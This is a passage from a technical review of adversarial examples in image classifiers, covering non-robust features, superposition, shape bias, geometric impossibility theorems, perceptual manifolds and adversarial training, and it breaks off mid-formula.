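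In the ordinary-attack column, the retrained network followed the visible animals more often than the added patterns (40.4% against 23.7%), the opposite of what Ilyas and colleagues had found. In Nakkiran's L2 version, which allowed changes five times as large as theirs, the network followed the added patterns slightly more often (33.2% against 27.3%). It seems well established that networks can learn from patterns people don't notice, but how much weight they give those patterns relative to visible cues depends on the details of the attack.

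Nakkiran also built a task in which the only cue is obvious. Each picture is all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. On a scale where black is −1 and white is +1, a simple linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 to every pixel. But when a standard network was trained until it had memorised 99.9% of 10,000 such images, a change of 0.01 was enough to change its answer on almost every test image. The same network was still robust after a single pass through the data, and lost its robustness while adjusting its decision boundary to fit the wrong labels.

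Engstrom and colleagues reply that they never meant to deny that bugs exist. They claim that fixing bugs won't be enough, because adversarial examples that use predictive features will remain. That seems right. Classifiers do use cues that people don't notice, and attackers do exploit them. But this doesn't show that robustness requires human-like understanding, because a classifier that used only human cues could still be fragile, as the network trained on black and white squares was. Stopping that network's training earlier fixed the problem.

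### Whether the fragile cues are really meaningless

A cue that people can't see may still come from something they would recognise. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021) distinguishes fragile patterns that are artifacts of the dataset from those that are small pieces of a meaningful whole, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. An attacker could reverse the second kind as easily as the first.

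To test for it, they trained networks on attacked images with wrong-looking labels, as Ilyas and colleagues had, so that the networks should learn only non-robust features. They then tested these networks on pictures filtered through a robust network, in which only robust features should be informative. If the two kinds of features were unrelated, the networks should have done no better than guessing. With random labels, the CIFAR-10 network scored between 21% and 23%, about twice the rate expected from guessing. Leakage might explain some of that, so the version with systematically shifted labels matters more. With those labels, networks scored only 11% to 14% on CIFAR-10, barely above chance, and 22% to 24% on nine ImageNet classes, where chance is 11%.

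The fragile and sturdy cues overlap, though the CIFAR-10 figures make the case look weaker than the title suggests. Where they do overlap, it is too strong to say that the cues mean nothing to people. A person would call whiskers an excellent sign of a cat but, unlike the classifier, wouldn't change their answer because the whiskers got slightly fainter. This weakens the inference that fragile cues lack meaning, and suggests that a network might become more robust by weighing familiar cues differently, without acquiring new concepts.

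### Superposition

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 attribute adversarial examples to how a network stores its features rather than to which features it learns. Each layer of a network turns the image into a list of numbers, and researchers often model a feature as a direction in the space of these lists. A layer with 20 numbers can have only 20 directions at right angles to one another. Networks appear to store many more features than that by letting the directions overlap, which is called superposition. This overlap works because most features are absent from any given image.

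The cost is interference. If feature i has strength aᵢ and a direction vᵢ of length 1, the network's reading of feature j is

aⱼ + the sum of aᵢ(vᵢ · vⱼ) over all other features i

Suppose the direction for "whiskers" overlaps by 0.1 with the directions for each of 50 other features. An ordinary photograph might contain two of those features at a strength of 1, which adds 0.2 to the reading for whiskers. An attacker who raises all 50 to a strength of only 0.2 adds 1.0, as much as real whiskers would. This applies the linear explanation of Goodfellow and colleagues to directions inside the network.

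Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea on toy networks trained to compress 100 features into 20 numbers and then reconstruct them. They controlled the amount of superposition by changing how often features were absent. Vulnerability rose with superposition, except for a dip where the features settled into pairs pointing in opposite directions. Adversarial training also reduced superposition. For real networks, they had only indirect evidence. They trained sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct a layer's numbers from a few features at a time, on versions of ResNet18, an ImageNet classifier, and found that the more robust versions were easier to reconstruct. They take this as a sign of less superposition, but they could not change superposition in a real network to test whether its robustness would change.

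Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, went further by forcing the class directions to overlap in a small artificial task. They could then use the overlaps to calculate the best attack in advance. The attacks that projected gradient descent found pointed in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. When they gave the network enough dimensions to keep all the classes at right angles, 1,000 attempted attacks produced no adversarial examples. The account also explains why attacks transfer between networks. Only 5% transferred between networks trained on uncorrelated data, which arranged their features differently each time, but 98% transferred when strong correlations in the data forced nearly the same arrangement on every network.

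Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers, a widely used type of image network, with a narrow layer just before the class scores. For each attack, they compared the side effects on the classes not involved with those the overlaps predict. On CIFAR-10, which has 10 classes, the correlation was 0.89 when the layer had 2 numbers but only 0.16 when it had 10. Overlap in this layer therefore explains the attacks very well when the layer has far fewer numbers than there are classes, and rather poorly when it has as many, although features in earlier layers may still overlap. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary.

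In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) tries to connect this account to that of Ilyas and colleagues. He gave a toy network 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, to represent robust and non-robust features. Adversarial training made the network drop exactly the 70 weak ones at every setting he tried, which left fewer features to pack together. But the set-up nearly guarantees this result. A weak feature could never exceed 0.2, while the limit on the attacker's changes, a tenth of the average size of the whole input, was roughly 0.9 or more. That is several times what the attacker needed to erase a weak feature, so the network couldn't rely on one.

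If superposition explains a large share of adversarial examples, it matters less whether classifiers rely on cues that mean nothing to people. An attack could look like noise even if a person would recognise every feature the network stores, because it nudges dozens of unrelated features at once. Stevinson and colleagues point out that the same feature may be robust in one arrangement and brittle in another. More capacity or a better arrangement of features would then improve robustness without giving the network human-like understanding. This supports the view that capacity and training are enough, but there is still little evidence from full-sized networks.

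### Shape and texture

Classifiers also differ from people in how they use cues that everyone can see. Robert Geirhos and colleagues showed this in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2019) with pictures in which two cues conflict, such as the outline of a cat filled in with the skin of an elephant. Someone who answers "cat" has followed the shape, and someone who answers "elephant" has followed the texture. The shape bias leaves out all other answers:

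shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

People score about 96%. *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (2020) puts ordinary ImageNet networks at about 25%.

The gap between classifiers and people in how strongly they favor shape over texture has narrowed a great deal. ViT-22B, a vision transformer with 22 billion weights that Google researchers described in 2023, has a shape bias of 87%. Its training did not include adversarial examples, so a strong preference for shape can come from scale and ordinary data. This result is evidence against the view that classifiers without concepts will always rely on texture. Reliance on texture is also weak evidence that classifiers use cues that mean nothing to people, since textures such as elephant skin are meaningful to people, even though they rely more on outlines.

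It is less clear whether a higher shape bias protects against attacks. The 2020 study found that adversarially trained networks prefer shape about 67% of the time, so robustness and shape bias occur together in those networks. Adversarial training also gave the networks smoother filters, which block pixel-level noise, and the study suggests this explains the link. Such smoothing would remove fine texture along with many perturbations, so it could cause both robustness and shape bias without either causing the other.

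Studies that raised shape bias by other means give little reason to expect it to improve robustness, though they tested natural damage to images, such as noise and blur, rather than attacks. *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* (2021) found that training first on pictures with altered styles raised both shape bias and robustness to such damage, while training first on drawings of edges raised shape bias but did not consistently improve robustness. The benefit seems to have come from the variety of styles. In *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness* (2024), networks with more shape bias were usually more robust to changes of style and less robust to noise.

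None of this shows how well a network with a shape bias of 87% would withstand an adaptive attacker. There is reason to doubt that it would, because the cue-conflict test measures which of two plainly visible cues a network follows, and an attack of 8/255 changes neither the outline nor the visible texture much. A network might follow outlines on every test picture and still compute them in a way that thousands of tiny pixel changes can disrupt.

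### Changes that matter to people but not to the classifier

Classifiers can also ignore things people care about. Jörn-Henrik Jacobsen and colleagues showed this in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) with a reversible network, which loses no information and can therefore run backwards from its final numbers to the image. Some of those numbers are the class scores, and the rest describe everything else in the picture. They combined the class scores of one image with the remaining numbers of another and ran the network backwards. The resulting pictures looked like the second image but had exactly the class scores of the first.

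A classifier's scores can stay the same while almost everything a person would notice in the image changes. The inputs that a network confidently labels "cat" include many pictures without a cat. Jacobsen and colleagues traced this to the usual training loss. Once a few cues are enough to predict the label, training with this loss does little to make the network use the others. A classifier that recognises birds by the blue sky has the same fault. If someone replaced the bird with a truck and left the sky unchanged, the classifier would still label the picture "bird".

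Florian Tramèr and colleagues, in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), argue that training against small changes can make the second fault worse. This can happen because the training relies on the assumption Dai questioned, that every image within the budget keeps its original label. When an image's correct label does change, a network that behaves as trained will misclassify it.

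For example, changing only four pixels from black to white might close the gap at the top of a certain handwritten 4 and turn it into a 9. With pixel values between 0 and 1, that is an L2 distance of √4 = 2. Turning a certain 0 into any other digit might take 20 pixels, a distance of about 4.5. A limit of 3 on the distance is then safe for the 0, but it would require the network to label the 4 as a 4 even after it has become a 9. A limit below 2 avoids this mistake but gives the 0 less protection than it could have.

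Tramèr and colleagues showed that this happens in practice. They changed digits within the budget so that people gave them a new label, while robust classifiers kept the old one. Some of these classifiers came with a mathematical proof that no change within the budget could alter their answer, which guaranteed that they would get these images wrong. Defences against ordinary adversarial examples made the networks worse on these images. Tramèr and colleagues attributed this partly to cues in the data that are too robust, meaning that they predict the label in the training set but stay the same even when the object changes.

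How much this matters depends on which meaning of "fixed" is used. The answer "4" on the new 9 would be correct on a leaderboard for robustness within a budget, but a failure for someone who wants full agreement with people. The two standards conflict most when the budget is large compared with the distance between classes, as with these digits, and less when people can hardly see the changes.

A perturbation budget that suited every image would have to be smaller where a small change alters what people see and larger where it doesn't. Setting it requires knowing what the images mean. But the people who design the training could supply that knowledge by labelling the doubtful cases or choosing the permitted changes more carefully, so the trade-off does not show that the classifier itself needs it.

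## Arguments from the geometry of image space

Several theorems from 2018 seem to rule out a robust classifier, which both sides of the argument about understanding assume could exist. They show that when inputs have enough dimensions, nearly every input can lie close to one with a different label, whatever method the classifier uses. If the theorems applied to photographs, neither better training nor human-like understanding would remove adversarial examples. A 2026 argument also starts from geometry but comes closer to the claim that human-like understanding is necessary. According to this argument, adversarial examples arise because networks confidently assign an enormous range of images to each class.

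### Concentration of measure

A random point on a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions has n coordinates whose squares add up to 1, so a typical coordinate has a size of about 1/√n. On an ordinary globe, where n is 3, that is 0.58, and random points fall at widely varying latitudes. When n is 3,072, as for a CIFAR-10 image, it is 0.018, and about 95% of the surface lies within 0.036 of the equator, whichever direction one calls north. Mathematicians call this concentration of measure.

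A classifier that labelled the northern half "cat" and the southern half "dog" would therefore have nearly every point close to its boundary. A cleverer boundary doesn't help. By a result called the isoperimetric inequality, no region covering half the sphere has fewer points within a given distance of it than a hemisphere does. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, use this to show that the share of the sphere within a distance ε of any such region is at least

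1 − √(π/8) · exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2)

For n = 3,072 and ε = 0.1, all but about one point in seven million on the unit sphere lie within ε of any region that fills at least half of it. By comparison, two random points are typically 1.57 apart along the surface. If a class fills no more than half of the sphere, an attacker can move almost any of its points out of the class by a distance of at most 0.1. The proof doesn't depend on neural networks, so it would apply equally to a person sorting the points.

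### The two-spheres experiment

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied a task in which a simple formula gives the correct label. Each input is a point in 500 dimensions that lies on one of two concentric spheres, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to identify which one. They trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million such points and found no errors when they tested it on 20 million new ones.

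They then attacked it with a version of projected gradient descent that returned each altered point to its original sphere, so the correct label could not change. Errors were too rare to find by random sampling, but the attack started from random points on the inner sphere and found an error near almost all of them, at an average distance of only 0.18. For comparison, the closest two points in a random sample of 10,000 were 1.25 apart.

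Geometry explains how errors can be rare and still lie close to a typical input. Gilmer and colleagues proved that the average distance to the nearest error is at most about z/√n, where z is the number of standard deviations above the mean at which a normal distribution has a tail as small as the error rate. With n = 500, an error rate of 1% (z = 2.33) limits the distance to about 0.10, and a rate of one in ten million (z = 5.2) limits it to about 0.23. Making errors 100,000 times rarer therefore only slightly more than doubles the limit. The team trained 60 networks of three designs, the largest with 29 million weights, and all came close to the limit for their error rate.

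This limit applies only to classifiers that make some errors. A rule that compares a point's distance from the centre with 1.15 makes none, and no attack that stays on the sphere can defeat it. One of the three designs could represent such a rule. Its decision boundary was always an ellipsoid, or stretched sphere, described by 500 numbers, and the network was perfect if each number lay between 0.59 and 1. With unlimited fresh data, training found a perfect solution. With a million training points, the network made no errors in 20 million tests, but well over half of the 500 numbers were outside that range. The numbers that were too high and too low cancelled out for a typical point, but the attack found points for which they didn't. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* remarks that a person would need fewer than a million examples to notice that every point is at one of two distances from the centre.

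A network can therefore score almost perfectly on a test without having learned a very simple rule, as people who think understanding is necessary would expect. But training on more data fixed this without changing the network's design. The training objective also mattered. When the team started the network at a perfect solution and continued ordinary training, the average loss fell, but after 1,000 steps the attack could find errors again. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) argues that a method based on the distances between points can solve the task almost perfectly, even under attack, from a modest amount of data.

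Gilmer and colleagues also checked whether the same limit could explain fragility on MNIST. They constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1% of the digits but lay at an average distance of 6.59 from a digit. The errors of an ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7% lay at an average distance of only 1.3, so geometry would allow a digit classifier of similar accuracy to be about five times as robust.

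### Errors in random noise

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, found a closer match between theory and real images by studying errors on noisy pictures. Suppose a linear classifier mislabels a certain picture 1% of the time when noise with a standard deviation of σ is added to every pixel value. The nearest misclassified picture is then σz away, where z is again 2.33, so the distance is 0.23 if σ is 0.1. A typical noisy version of a CIFAR-10 picture is much further away, at 0.1 × √3,072 ≈ 5.54, because the small changes to its 3,072 pixel values add up. An attacker who moves the picture straight towards the nearest error needs less than a twentieth of that distance.

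Ford and colleagues tested several neural networks, which aren't linear, on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and found the nearest errors roughly where this formula puts them. Noise with σ = 0.08 made an ImageNet network label a panda "miniature poodle" 0.1% of the time. The formula predicts such an error at a distance of 0.246, and an attack found one at 0.189. The agreement is far from exact, since an attack that could choose any wrong label succeeded at 0.024. The adversarially trained network departed most from the formula, and its errors were further away than predicted.

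A theorem establishes part of this link. Among all sets of errors that are equally likely under the noise, the set on one side of a flat boundary is the farthest from a typical noisy picture. So if a network mislabels 1% of the noisy versions of a photograph, at least half of those versions must lie within 2.33σ of an error, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. The theorem applies only to the noisy versions. For the clean photograph, Ford and colleagues observed the link in the networks they tested.

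The theorem allows a classifier to be robust if its errors in heavy noise are extremely rare. Ford and colleagues note that networks were clearly worse than people at labelling noisy pictures, so they had plenty of room to improve.

### Limits for every classifier

*Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) distinguishes limits that follow from a classifier's ordinary errors from limits that hold even if it makes none. The second kind is the greater threat to both positions. Shafahi and colleagues prove one such limit for images with pixel values between 0 and 1, which together form an n-dimensional cube. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) points out that this limit holds even for a perfect classifier, provided that no class is too densely packed.

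Take a class whose label the classifier gives to at most half of the cube, and draw a random picture from that class. With an L2 budget of ε, the probability that the classifier mislabels the picture, or that an attacker can make it do so, is at least

1 − U · exp(−2πε²) / (2πε)

Here U is how many times denser the class is at its densest point than it would be if its pictures were spread evenly over the cube. For the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5, the formula gives 93% when U = 1, which describes pure noise. The guarantee disappears once U passes about 15. A class of noise pictures in which just four of the 3,072 pixel values always stay in the lower half of their range already has a U of 2⁴, or 16. Real photographs are far more constrained, since neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours.

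A larger budget makes the guarantee harder to avoid. With ε = 10, which Shafahi and colleagues use to illustrate attacks on a large photograph, avoiding it would require about 900 of roughly 150,000 values to stay in half of their range. But for the L-infinity budget of 8/255, the formula gives no guarantee, even for pure noise. Shafahi and colleagues offer a tighter version for classes that fill only a small part of the cube, but they conclude that the existence of adversarial examples is inherently harder to prove in this norm.

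They also show that high dimensionality alone does not cause fragility. Suppose each pixel in an MNIST digit is replaced by a two-by-two block of identical pixels. This quadruples the number of dimensions but only doubles the L2 norm of the picture and the L2 change needed to fool every possible classifier. Ordinary networks were much easier to fool on the enlarged digits, but adversarially trained networks behaved as the theorem predicts. The extra fragility of the ordinary networks therefore came from their training.

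Digits enlarged in this way have 3,136 dimensions, about as many as CIFAR-10 images, yet CIFAR-10 classifiers were far more vulnerable even after adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues attribute this to the pictures within each CIFAR-10 class varying more, which makes the classes less concentrated. They call the question whether adversarial examples are inevitable "an ill-posed one", because the answer depends on the images, the attacker's strength and the norm.

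Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, start from a different assumption. They suppose that pictures come from a generator, which takes d random numbers from a normal distribution and turns them into an image. Moving the list of numbers by a distance of 1 changes the image by at most L. If no class contains more than half of the pictures, then for any classifier at least this share of pictures has a different label within a distance η:

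1 − √(π/2) · exp(−η²/(2L²))

At η = 2L the share is 83%. Rescaling the images to match the average size of the lists of numbers gives a typical image a size of about √d. With L = 1 and d = 10,000, changing an image by 2% of its size is then enough to reach that share.

The theorem of Fawzi and colleagues applies to any classifier, including people. They conclude that if people really do withstand small changes, natural images can't come from a smooth generator with many independent inputs. This reading seems right, because the theorem counts every nearby change of label, including those where the correct label changes too. On data from such a generator, a perfect classifier would switch from "cat" to "dog" exactly where the animal changes, which would not be considered an adversarial example.

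*Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations* (2021) has a similar weakness when used as evidence about photographs. Its bound covers all possible images, nearly all of which look like noise that people would not label.

Another theorem by Fawzi and colleagues gives some support to the idea that classifiers should model how images arise. If a classifier first replaces its input with the nearest image the generator could have made, an attacker who may change the input in any way needs a change at least half as large as one who must stay among the generator's images. This guarantee helps only as much as the generator is accurate, and the classifier could still be fragile on the generator's images.

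### Natural images fill very little of the space

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, reverse the impossibility argument by assuming that a robust classifier exists and deriving what must then be true of the images. They show that at least one class must have most of its images in a tiny part of the space. If the largest possible image has size 1, the volume of that part is at most exp(−nε) times the volume of everything the classifier assigns to the class. For n = 3,072 and ε = 0.01, this is about one part in 20 trillion. Since people label photographs quite robustly, Pal and colleagues infer that natural images are probably concentrated in this way.

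Concentration alone doesn't guarantee that a robust classifier exists, because two classes might be concentrated in the same small region. Pal and colleagues therefore also prove that one exists if each class is concentrated in its own small region and few of its pictures are within 2ε of another class's region. This classifier gives each region's label to everything within ε of that region. They also construct an example on a sphere where one class is packed so tightly around a point that U becomes infinite. Shafahi and colleagues' bound then gives no guarantee, and a flat boundary separates the classes robustly.

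These results rule out the general impossibility claim, but they don't show how to find the robust classifier or whether training will ever find it. They also don't establish how well separated the classes are in real image collections. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) similarly describes the sphere theorems as a warning about geometry that probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

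Concentration also makes robustness harder to achieve. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, observe that if photographs occupy a low-dimensional sheet in a space with thousands of dimensions, many directions lead off the sheet. A network can label everything on the sheet correctly and still mislabel images just off it, because the training photographs provide little information about the correct labels there. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also prove that correcting this by adversarial training around each photograph uses data inefficiently.

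### Perceptual manifolds

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, investigate what networks do with all this unused space. Fort is the researcher who described adversarial training as enumeration. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class c as the set of all inputs to which the network gives that class with high confidence, normally above 0.9:

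PM(c) = all x in the cube [0, 1]^D with p(c | x) > 0.9

D is the number of pixel values. The perceptual manifold for "cat" may contain photographs of cats, but it also contains anything else that the network confidently calls a cat. To sample it, Salvatore and colleagues used a procedure much like an attack:

1. Start with pure noise, drawing every pixel value evenly between 0 and 1.
2. Move the pixel values a little in the direction that raises the logarithm of p(c | x).
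3. Clip any value that has left the range from 0 to 1.
4. Repeat until the probability passes the threshold, then save the picture.

They estimated the dimension of the saved pictures in two ways. The participation ratio uses the variance of the pictures along each of their principal directions, written λ₁, λ₂ and so on:

participation ratio = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Three directions with equal variance give a ratio of 3. If the variances are 10, 0.1 and 0.1, the ratio is 1.04, because nearly all the variation is in one direction.

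The two-nearest-neighbour estimate compares each picture's distances to its closest and second-closest neighbours. The second distance is typically 41% longer than the first in two dimensions, 3.5% longer in 20, and only 0.14% longer in 500, so one can estimate the dimension from the ratios of these distances. The method underestimates the dimension unless the number of samples grows exponentially with it, so the large values below are lower bounds.

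| Pictures | Participation ratio | Two-nearest-neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs of one class | about 10 | about 20 |
| Ordinary CIFAR-10 network | about 3,060 of 3,072 | at least 500 |
| Most robust CIFAR-10 networks tested | about 250 | about 150 |
| CLIP, "a photo of a cat", small images | 2,650 of 3,072 | at least 412 |
| Full-size photographs of scenes such as bedrooms | about 20 | about 45 |
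| CLIP, full-size images | over 135,000 of 150,528 | at least 3,450 |

The ordinary CIFAR-10 network had a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0%. An ordinary ImageNet network gave a similar result, with a participation ratio above 130,000, compared with about 20 for photographs. Because volume usually grows exponentially with dimension, Salvatore and colleagues argue that networks confidently label as cats exponentially many images that people would not. They call this exponential misalignment and believe it is why adversarial examples exist, since if the "cat" set fills nearly the whole space, every picture of a dog must be close to it.

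### CLIP and the gibberish control

CLIP, a vision-language model, scores how well a picture matches a piece of text. Researchers can use it as a classifier by comparing a picture with several captions, which lets them test whether training with language produces narrower categories. Salvatore and colleagues defined CLIP's perceptual manifold for a caption as all pictures whose similarity score with that caption is at least 0.6.

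The sets were again enormous, and the samples looked like noise. As a control, the team used the meaningless caption "kjdbfkw hsafj asjf gjkbg". Its perceptual manifold had about the same dimension as those for real captions such as "a photo of a bedroom". The size of the set therefore depends little on the caption's meaning.

The threshold of 0.6 excludes ordinary photographs of cats from the "cat" set, because photographs that fit a simple caption usually score only about 0.3, and plain noise scores about 0.25. The experiment shows that CLIP can score noise-like pictures as better matches for a caption than real photographs. This is a striking failure, but the experiment doesn't measure the range of pictures that CLIP would label "cat" in normal use. The result counts against the idea that learning from language is enough for human-like categories, but it can't show whether robustness requires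 such categories.

### The comparison of 18 networks

If large perceptual manifolds cause adversarial examples, more robust networks should have smaller manifolds. Salvatore and colleagues tested this prediction on 18 CIFAR-10 networks with robust accuracies from 0% to above 70%. The manifolds' dimension fell as robust accuracy rose, although nobody had trained the networks to reduce it. A smaller set of ImageNet networks showed the same trend.

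In the most robust networks, some samples also became recognisable. In one network with a robust accuracy of 71.07%, the deer, dog and horse samples were recognisable, and these classes had participation ratios of 80, 133 and 140. In another, with a robust accuracy of 60.04%, the dog and horse samples were recognisable, with participation ratios of 307 and 289. Samples from the many classes with higher dimensions still looked like noise.

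A third network fits the theory less well. It had a robust accuracy of 43.21%, but its participation ratios ranged from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs, and none of its samples were recognisable. A network can evidently gain considerable robustness while its confident categories remain almost as large and as unlike human categories as those of an ordinary network.

### How dimension affects distance

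Salvatore and colleagues use a simple model to explain why a set with more dimensions should be easier to reach. They replace the perceptual manifold with a d-dimensional ellipsoid centred at a random point of the cube, and calculate the expected squared distance to it from a random image:

(D − d)/6 + (√(d/6) − R)²

The first term covers the directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent. The random image and the centre have an expected squared difference of 1/6 in each of these directions, so with D = 3,072 the first term is 3,052/6 ≈ 509 for d = 20, but only 12/6 = 2 for d = 3,060. The second term counts only if √(d/6) is larger than R, the root mean square of the ellipsoid's semi-axes.

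The second term covers the directions in which the ellipsoid extends but may not reach far enough. In their simulation the semi-axes varied evenly between 6 and 30, which makes R about 19.3. For d = 20, √(d/6) is only 1.8, so the second term is zero. For d = 3,060, it is (22.6 − 19.3)² ≈ 11. As d rises from 20 to 3,060, the total falls from about 509 to about 13. Salvatore and colleagues report a value nearer 50 for a full-dimensional ellipsoid. The formula gives a lower value because it treats the ellipsoid as a sphere, which understates the distance when the axes are very unequal.

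Both figures are much smaller than the 512 expected between two random images. But an attack of 8/255 can move a CIFAR-10 image by a squared distance of at most about 3, which is less than even the smaller figure. The model explains why a high-dimensional set is relatively close, but not why such small attacks succeed. Distances measured on real networks are better evidence. They ranged from about 600 for the smallest perceptual manifolds to nearly zero for the largest, and were slightly shorter when the search started from a photograph instead of noise.

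### Whether robustness requires smaller manifolds

Salvatore and colleagues infer that networks can't become robust until their perceptual manifolds have about as few dimensions as human categories. However, the saved pictures keep traces of the noise they started from. A million pictures of pure noise, with no network involved, would have a participation ratio of about 3,063, so the ordinary network's 3,060 mostly reflects the starting noise. This still matters, because it means that a tiny change turns almost any noise into a confident "cat". But dimension and distance then both largely reflect how far the search has to move, so the correlation between them adds little independent support.

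The 0.9 confidence threshold causes another problem. Multiplying all of a network's class scores by the same positive constant changes neither its labels nor its true robust accuracy, but it changes which images pass the threshold. If the constant is small enough, no image passes, so even a completely fragile network can have an empty perceptual manifold. A small manifold therefore doesn't guarantee robustness. The threshold may also exaggerate the trend across the 18 networks. Robust networks typically give a correctly labelled test photograph a probability of only 60% to 70%, so the search has to go further to reach 0.9 and loses more of the starting noise.

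The human figure of 10 to 20 dimensions comes from photographs, which are only some of the images people would accept as examples of a class. People still see a cat after any change of up to 8/255 in each pixel value, so the set of images they call cats includes a small 3,072-dimensional box around every cat photograph. Strictly, the whole set therefore has 3,072 dimensions. These boxes would barely affect the participation ratio, because they are so small compared with the differences between photographs. People also accept drawings, odd colours and a good deal of visible noise. A fair comparison would start from noise and change it until people confidently saw a cat, and the resulting images would surely contain more noise than photographs do. The networks' sets would probably still be vastly larger, since people don't see cats in plain noise, but comparing 3,060 dimensions with 20 doesn't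 measure that gap.

Robustness within a budget doesn't logically require the gap to close, either. Pal and colleagues' construction shows why. If the classes are far enough apart, a classifier can correctly label everything within ε of a photograph and divide the rest of the cube arbitrarily among the ten classes, with full confidence. It would withstand every permitted attack on photographs but still confidently label countless noise images as cats. Training may never produce such a classifier, and results from the 18 networks suggest that robustness and behaviour on noise improve together in practice. Smaller manifolds would be required by definition only if robustness meant full agreement with people, including agreement that noise shows nothing.

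Low dimension also does not imply understanding. A set of pictures can vary in only 20 ways, none of which has anything to do with cats. Salvatore and colleagues found that the main directions of variation in the robust networks' samples matched those of natural photographs only slightly better than chance. The recognisable deer and horses are better evidence that robustness is linked to understanding, but they came from adversarially trained networks, into which nobody had built any concept of an animal. This fits the view that training can produce human-like cues at least as well as it fits the view that networks need those cues before they can become robust.

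A direct test would be to shrink a network's perceptual manifolds by some means other than adversarial training, hold its typical confidence fixed, and see whether its robust accuracy rises. The correlation across existing networks can't establish whether smaller manifolds cause robustness, because adversarial training could produce both without either causing the other.

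## How far adversarial training and scale have gone

The case for better training depends mainly on adversarial training, the leading defence since 2017. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy has risen from 44% to about 74%, helped by larger networks and hundreds of millions of generated images. Closing the rest of the gap this way seems to require an impractical amount of computation, although results on ImageNet give some reason to doubt this.

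### Training against the worst case

Mądry and colleagues wrote the goal of adversarial training as two nested problems:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

S is the set of permitted changes to an image. The attacker's inner problem is to find the change δ in S that raises the loss most, and the developer's outer problem is to find weights θ that keep this worst loss low. If the worst loss were close to zero on every image, no change in S could fool the classifier.

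Nobody can solve either problem exactly for a neural network, so training alternates between them:

1. Take a small batch of labelled images.
2. Start from a random point within each image's budget and run projected gradient descent against the current weights. The team used 7 steps for CIFAR-10.
3. Calculate how the loss on the attacked images would change with each weight, using the original labels.
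4. Adjust the weights slightly to lower that loss, then repeat with a new batch and fresh attacks.

The third step treats the attacked images as fixed, although the worst change to an image depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this shortcut. If the loss is smooth and the attack has found the worst change, adjusting the weights to lower the loss on the attacked image also lowers the worst-case loss. Real networks aren't perfectly smooth and projected gradient descent only approximates the worst change, but the loss on attacked images fell steadily in the team's experiments.

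The attack used in training has to be strong. When Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on the single-step fast gradient sign method, it labelled 95.1% of test images correctly under that attack but 0% under projected gradient descent, a multi-step attack. The single-step attack produces such a narrow range of perturbations that the network had learned to recognise them.

Training against strong attacks takes a lot of compute. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, calculate that an ordinary training step takes about as much compute as running the network on the images three times. With a ten-step attack and a loss that compares the network's answers before and after the attack, a step takes the equivalent of 27 runs, nine times as much.

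A linear classifier shows how this training can remove fragile cues. Under attack, a weight helps only if its cue contributes more to the score than the attacker can take away. In the example of birds and trucks, the attacker can take away more than the checkerboard pattern contributes but much less than the blue sky does, so training favors dropping the checkerboard and keeping the sky. It needs no information about what either cue means.

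### Why robustness may need more data

The argument for better training assumes that some network can label the attacked images correctly. Yao-Yuan Yang and colleagues tested part of this assumption in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) by measuring distances between photographs. Any two CIFAR-10 training photographs from different classes differ by at least about 0.21 in some pixel value. If an attack can change each pixel value by up to 8/255, attacking both photographs could close a gap of at most 0.063. Some classifier could therefore be robust on every training photograph, but training has to find one that is also robust around new photographs.

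Networks often fail at exactly this. Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues, in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018), observed that a CIFAR-10 network could withstand almost every attack on its training images and still fail on more than half of the attacked test images. They used a simple model to show why. Each image is

x = y·θ* + noise

where y is +1 or −1 for the two classes, θ* is a fixed pattern, and the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ for every value.

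Suppose each image has 3,072 values, each entry of θ* is +1 or −1, and σ is 4. One training image, multiplied by its label, can serve as the weights of a linear classifier. The noise in those weights mostly cancels on new images, so the error rate is below 0.1%. But an attacker can exploit every noisy weight, and changing each value by 0.5 is enough to raise the error rate to about 98%. Averaging the weights from ten training images removes enough noise to lower the error rate under the same attack to about 0.2%.

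Schmidt and colleagues proved a general version. With d values per image and σ proportional to d^(1/4), one example is enough for ordinary accuracy, but every learning method needs at least roughly

ε²√d / log d

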